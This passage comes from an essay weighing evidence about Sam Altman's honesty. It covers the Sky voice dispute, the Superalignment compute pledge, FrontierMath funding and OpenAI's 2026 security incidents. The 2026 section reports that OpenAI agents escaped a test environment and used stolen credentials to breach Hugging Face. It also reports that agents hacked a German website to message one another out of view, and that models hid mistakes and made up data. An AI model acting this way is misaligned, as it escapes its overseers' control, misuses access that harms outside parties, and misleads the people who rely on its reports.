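Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. She wrote that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues she had to decide at that stage. No court therefore weighed the former employees' claims as part of that brief, though her refusal does not count against their honesty.

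### Scarlett Johansson and the Sky voice

The dispute over Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices, began in the same month as the one over exit terms, and this time the documents supported Altman. OpenAI introduced the voice in September 2023, and many listeners thought it sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*.

On 20 May 2024 OpenAI said it would pause the Sky voice. Hours later Johansson said that Altman had asked her the previous September to provide a voice for ChatGPT, and that her lawyer had contacted him before the company took Sky down (Gerut, 2024, *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel*). She had declined the offer, and said Altman asked again in May 2024, just before OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a new model that used the Sky voice. Altman posted one word about the demonstration, "her".

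Altman replied that OpenAI had cast the actress behind Sky "before any outreach" to Johansson, Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI said it could not name the actress for privacy reasons. Altman's claim about the casting was specific and checkable, and it would have been good evidence for the board's charge if it had been false.

According to The Spokesman-Review's *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show*, Washington Post reporters found that OpenAI had hired the actress behind the voice months before Altman contacted Johansson. The company had asked for voices that sounded between 25 and 45 years old and were "warm, engaging (and) charismatic", and had not asked for an imitation of Johansson. OpenAI supplied the documents and presumably chose which ones, but the reporters also interviewed several people involved in the casting.

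The casting date does not rule out deliberate imitation, because a company could have picked an actress because she sounded like Johansson before trying to hire Johansson herself. OpenAI also maintained that the resemblance was a coincidence. Altman's post makes it hard to believe that he was not thinking of *Her*, but he could have enjoyed the comparison without having planned it, and it would be odd to invite that comparison publicly while trying to hide an imitation.

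Altman may have behaved badly towards Johansson, who had refused him once and did not want to be associated with the product. But the available records support what he said about the casting, so if the dispute is evidence about his candor at all, it is mildly in his favor.

### The computing power promised to Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, four months before the dismissal. Its job was to work out how to control AI systems that might become more intelligent than all humans combined. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led the team. OpenAI publicly promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means the chips and processing time needed to train and run AI models.

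OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, days after both leaders announced their departures. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI's quarterly budgets never gave it close to 20%, and that senior managers routinely turned down its requests for more. Leike had said under his own name that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute".

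It is fairly well established that OpenAI did not deliver the computing power to this team. Whether it had broken its promise by then depends on how the 20% was meant to be calculated, which one of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% in each of the first three years and the remaining 14% to 17% in the last. Ten months into the pledge, OpenAI was well behind if it had promised 20% each year, but on the slowest schedule it owed the team less than 1% by that point.

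Few people who read the announcement would have guessed that it meant computing power would arrive on the slowest schedule the wording allowed, and by disbanding the team, OpenAI ensured that this group would never get the rest. The vagueness is a little suspicious, because a company that wanted credit for a promise without having to keep it would write it this way, though a company in a hurry might do the same. If OpenAI had given a figure in chip-hours for each year, its staff could have held managers to it.

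A promise is dishonest if the person making it does not intend to keep it, so the important evidence is about what OpenAI intended in July 2023. One source said the team had been short of chips from the start, as one would expect if the pledge was insincere. Five others said the shortage got worse after November 2023. By then Sutskever, the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over chips, had voted to fire Altman, had lost, and was no longer at work. On that account, OpenAI meant to keep its promise but neglected it once Sutskever was gone, which would not be dishonest but may be just as bad for safety.

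Altman's role is unclear. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Kahn's sources said Murati took part in the decisions. Altman presumably approved such a prominent pledge, and it would be surprising if he did not know how OpenAI was dividing its scarcest resource. He and Brockman answered Leike's criticism with a joint post about testing and security. The passages Kahn quotes from it do not address whether the team had received its share. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

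The pledge would be directly relevant to the board's complaint if Altman had assured the old directors that the team was getting the promised chips. Those directors, including Sutskever, were still in office for the first four months after the pledge, so a false assurance would have been risky. None of them is known to have mentioned any such assurance.

Closing the team was a separate decision that an honest chief executive could have made. Campbell told the jury in 2026 that OpenAI also dissolved the AGI Readiness Team at the end of 2024. She thought OpenAI would struggle to fulfill its mission without those teams' work, according to The Mendocino Voice. Her criticism is of OpenAI's priorities, and it could be right even if Altman is truthful.

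### The funding of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created to test AI models. The problems had never appeared elsewhere, so they could not have been in a model's training data. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2%. No earlier model had scored more than about 2%.

OpenAI had paid for the test. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had apparently told Epoch AI to keep this secret until the day it unveiled o3. The funding got little notice until an Epoch AI contractor complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been told about it. There were more than 60 of them, according to The Decoder, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized and said that OpenAI's contract had prevented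 an earlier disclosure.

OpenAI also had the answers to most of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 questions and can see the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 held back for independent checks. It therefore had up to 250 solved problems from a test whose value depended on secrecy. This access does not prove that OpenAI trained o3 on them, and Epoch AI said the two had a verbal agreement against it. But people judging the score OpenAI reported needed to know that it owned the questions.

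OpenAI clearly withheld information here. But the episode is almost useless as evidence about Altman, because nobody has shown that he negotiated the contract, knew about the secrecy clause or decided what to say about o3's score. Companies often insist on confidentiality in research contracts, and even a scrupulously honest chief executive of a large company might never see one of this size. The episode would be stronger evidence about Altman if a message surfaced in which he asked for the funding to stay hidden until the launch.

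### The security incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Chan (2026) traced much of that autumn's turmoil to the breach in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI's account of the breach raises a question similar to the old board's, because people who were supposed to oversee the company said it had not told them enough.

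On 10 August Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security lapses. In its 31 August reply, OpenAI described new safety measures, including automatic shutdown, but did not hand over a log of the hack, according to Democracy Now!'s *El congresista estadounidense Greg Casar critica a OpenAI por ocultar información* (2026).

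Two months later, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman with a more serious complaint. They said two employees had warned executives months before the breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the lawmakers, the executives answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the August reply had not mentioned these warnings. The lawmakers relied on The New York Times for the warnings, so their letter does not independently confirm them.

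If the report is right, OpenAI left out what lawmakers investigating the breach would most have wanted to know. The omission counts against Altman only if there is evidence that he knew of the warnings by 31 August, and the letter mentions only "executives". It would also help to know how the lawmakers worded their questions. Companies answering Congress tend to have lawyers draft replies that volunteer as little as possible, so an incomplete answer is likely whether or not the chief executive is candid.

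Rep. Greg Casar's office said in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither company's answer met the standard of transparency he had asked for. Because the companies have different chief executives, this rough comparison suggests that the complaint has as much to do with how AI companies treat Congress as with Altman. The later allegation about ignored warnings concerns only OpenAI, so the comparison does not cover it.

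Another incident became public four days after OpenAI answered Congress about its security lapses. In May 2026, the company's agents had hacked a German website and turned it into a message board for one another. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had learned of this "weeks ago but kept it under wraps". If "weeks" is accurate, some of them probably knew when the company replied. Again, the officials are unnamed. Companies have a legitimate reason to investigate a breach before announcing it, though that reason weakens once lawmakers have asked.

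OpenAI became more open soon afterwards. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in mid-September the company disclosed six cases in which its models had hidden mistakes or made up data, and explained how it would report such incidents in future. This is consistent with candor, but embarrassment could also explain it, because the disclosure came a week after *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) reported on fresh demands for information. A damaging disclosure that nobody had asked for would be better evidence of candor.

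In the autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni said OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests. All three say they never gave confidential information to outsiders.

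The reported reasons differ. Korbak said OpenAI told him it objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. The Democrats' letter instead cited Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at another safety group, in which the three had turned on disappearing messages. Both could be true, since OpenAI may have had more than one complaint. The dispute would bear on Altman's candor if he had personally given a reason he knew to be false, but so far it is about whether OpenAI treated its staff fairly.

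### Could an honest chief executive have had the same record?

People who suspect Altman of dishonesty can easily find incidents that seem to confirm it, and some critics have collected them systematically. Fortune's *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light* (2025) described a collection that two watchdog groups compiled about OpenAI's leadership. The collection is useful to researchers, but the groups were looking for problems, so it is little help in judging how often Altman or his company gets things right.

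A large company will produce embarrassing statements even under honest management. If OpenAI made 200 checkable statements on contentious subjects in two years, and careful, truthful people got 3% of them wrong, six would be false, enough to fill a long article. The number of errors is informative only alongside how many statements OpenAI made and how often similar companies err, and nobody seems to have counted either.

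In May 2024, the exit agreements, the Sky voice and the missing computing power all became news within about two weeks, and Fortune (2024) referred to "a laundry list of PR problems". Toner's interview came out at the end of that month, so people who heard her say that Altman had lied to the board had just read three stories that seemed to support her. Taken separately, the exit agreements support her somewhat, the computing power story depends on how OpenAI meant a vague promise, and Altman appears to have told the truth about the Sky voice.

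His defenders can also point out that OpenAI corrected some of its mistakes quickly. It began releasing former employees from their agreements in about a week and paused the Sky voice almost at once. But people correct themselves as readily when they are caught as when they were honestly mistaken, so a correction is much better evidence of candor if it comes before anyone complains. OpenAI had about a month to tell former staff that it had found the equity clause, but no published account says it did so before the Vox story.

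Altman's defenders can also point to how little has turned up since 2023. Reporters, former employees, lawmakers and Musk's lawyers have all examined him closely, but none of these later controversies includes a dated statement about something important and proof that he knew it was false. If he lied as habitually as Sutskever's memo claimed, one might expect such a case by now.

That argument would be stronger if outsiders could see more. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, observed that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Lies about them would often stay hidden, and a chief executive so closely watched would have reason to be careful with his words. The lack of a clear case helps Altman a little, mostly on subjects such as the Sky casting, where reporters could check what he said.

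The table rates each event only as evidence about Altman's candor. Some that rate poorly are serious matters in their own right.

| Event | What was said | What was later shown | Support for the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements, May 2024 | Altman said he had not known what was happening | He had signed papers containing the equity provisions; Kwon's team had found the clause about a month earlier | Weakly, though more than any other event here |
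| Sky voice, May 2024 | Altman said OpenAI cast the actress before approaching Johansson | Records and interviews supported him | Not at all |
| Superalignment pledge, July 2023 | OpenAI promised 20% of its secured computing power over four years | Six sources said the team got nowhere near that; OpenAI disbanded it within a year | Weakly |
| FrontierMath, December 2024 | OpenAI advertised o3's score on a test whose funding it had kept quiet | It had commissioned the questions and had most of the answers; Altman's role is unknown | Not at all |
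| Former employees' brief, April 2025 | Markov declared that Altman had lied to employees | His reported reasoning rests on the exit agreements | Not at all, beyond those agreements |
| Reply to Congress, August 2026 | OpenAI described the breach and its new safeguards | It reportedly left out staff warnings; whether Altman knew of them is unclear | Weakly |
| German website hack, disclosed September 2026 | OpenAI had not announced it | Unnamed officials had reportedly known for weeks | Not at all, unless Altman was among them |
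| Researchers' dismissal, autumn 2026 | OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information | The researchers dispute this | Not at all |
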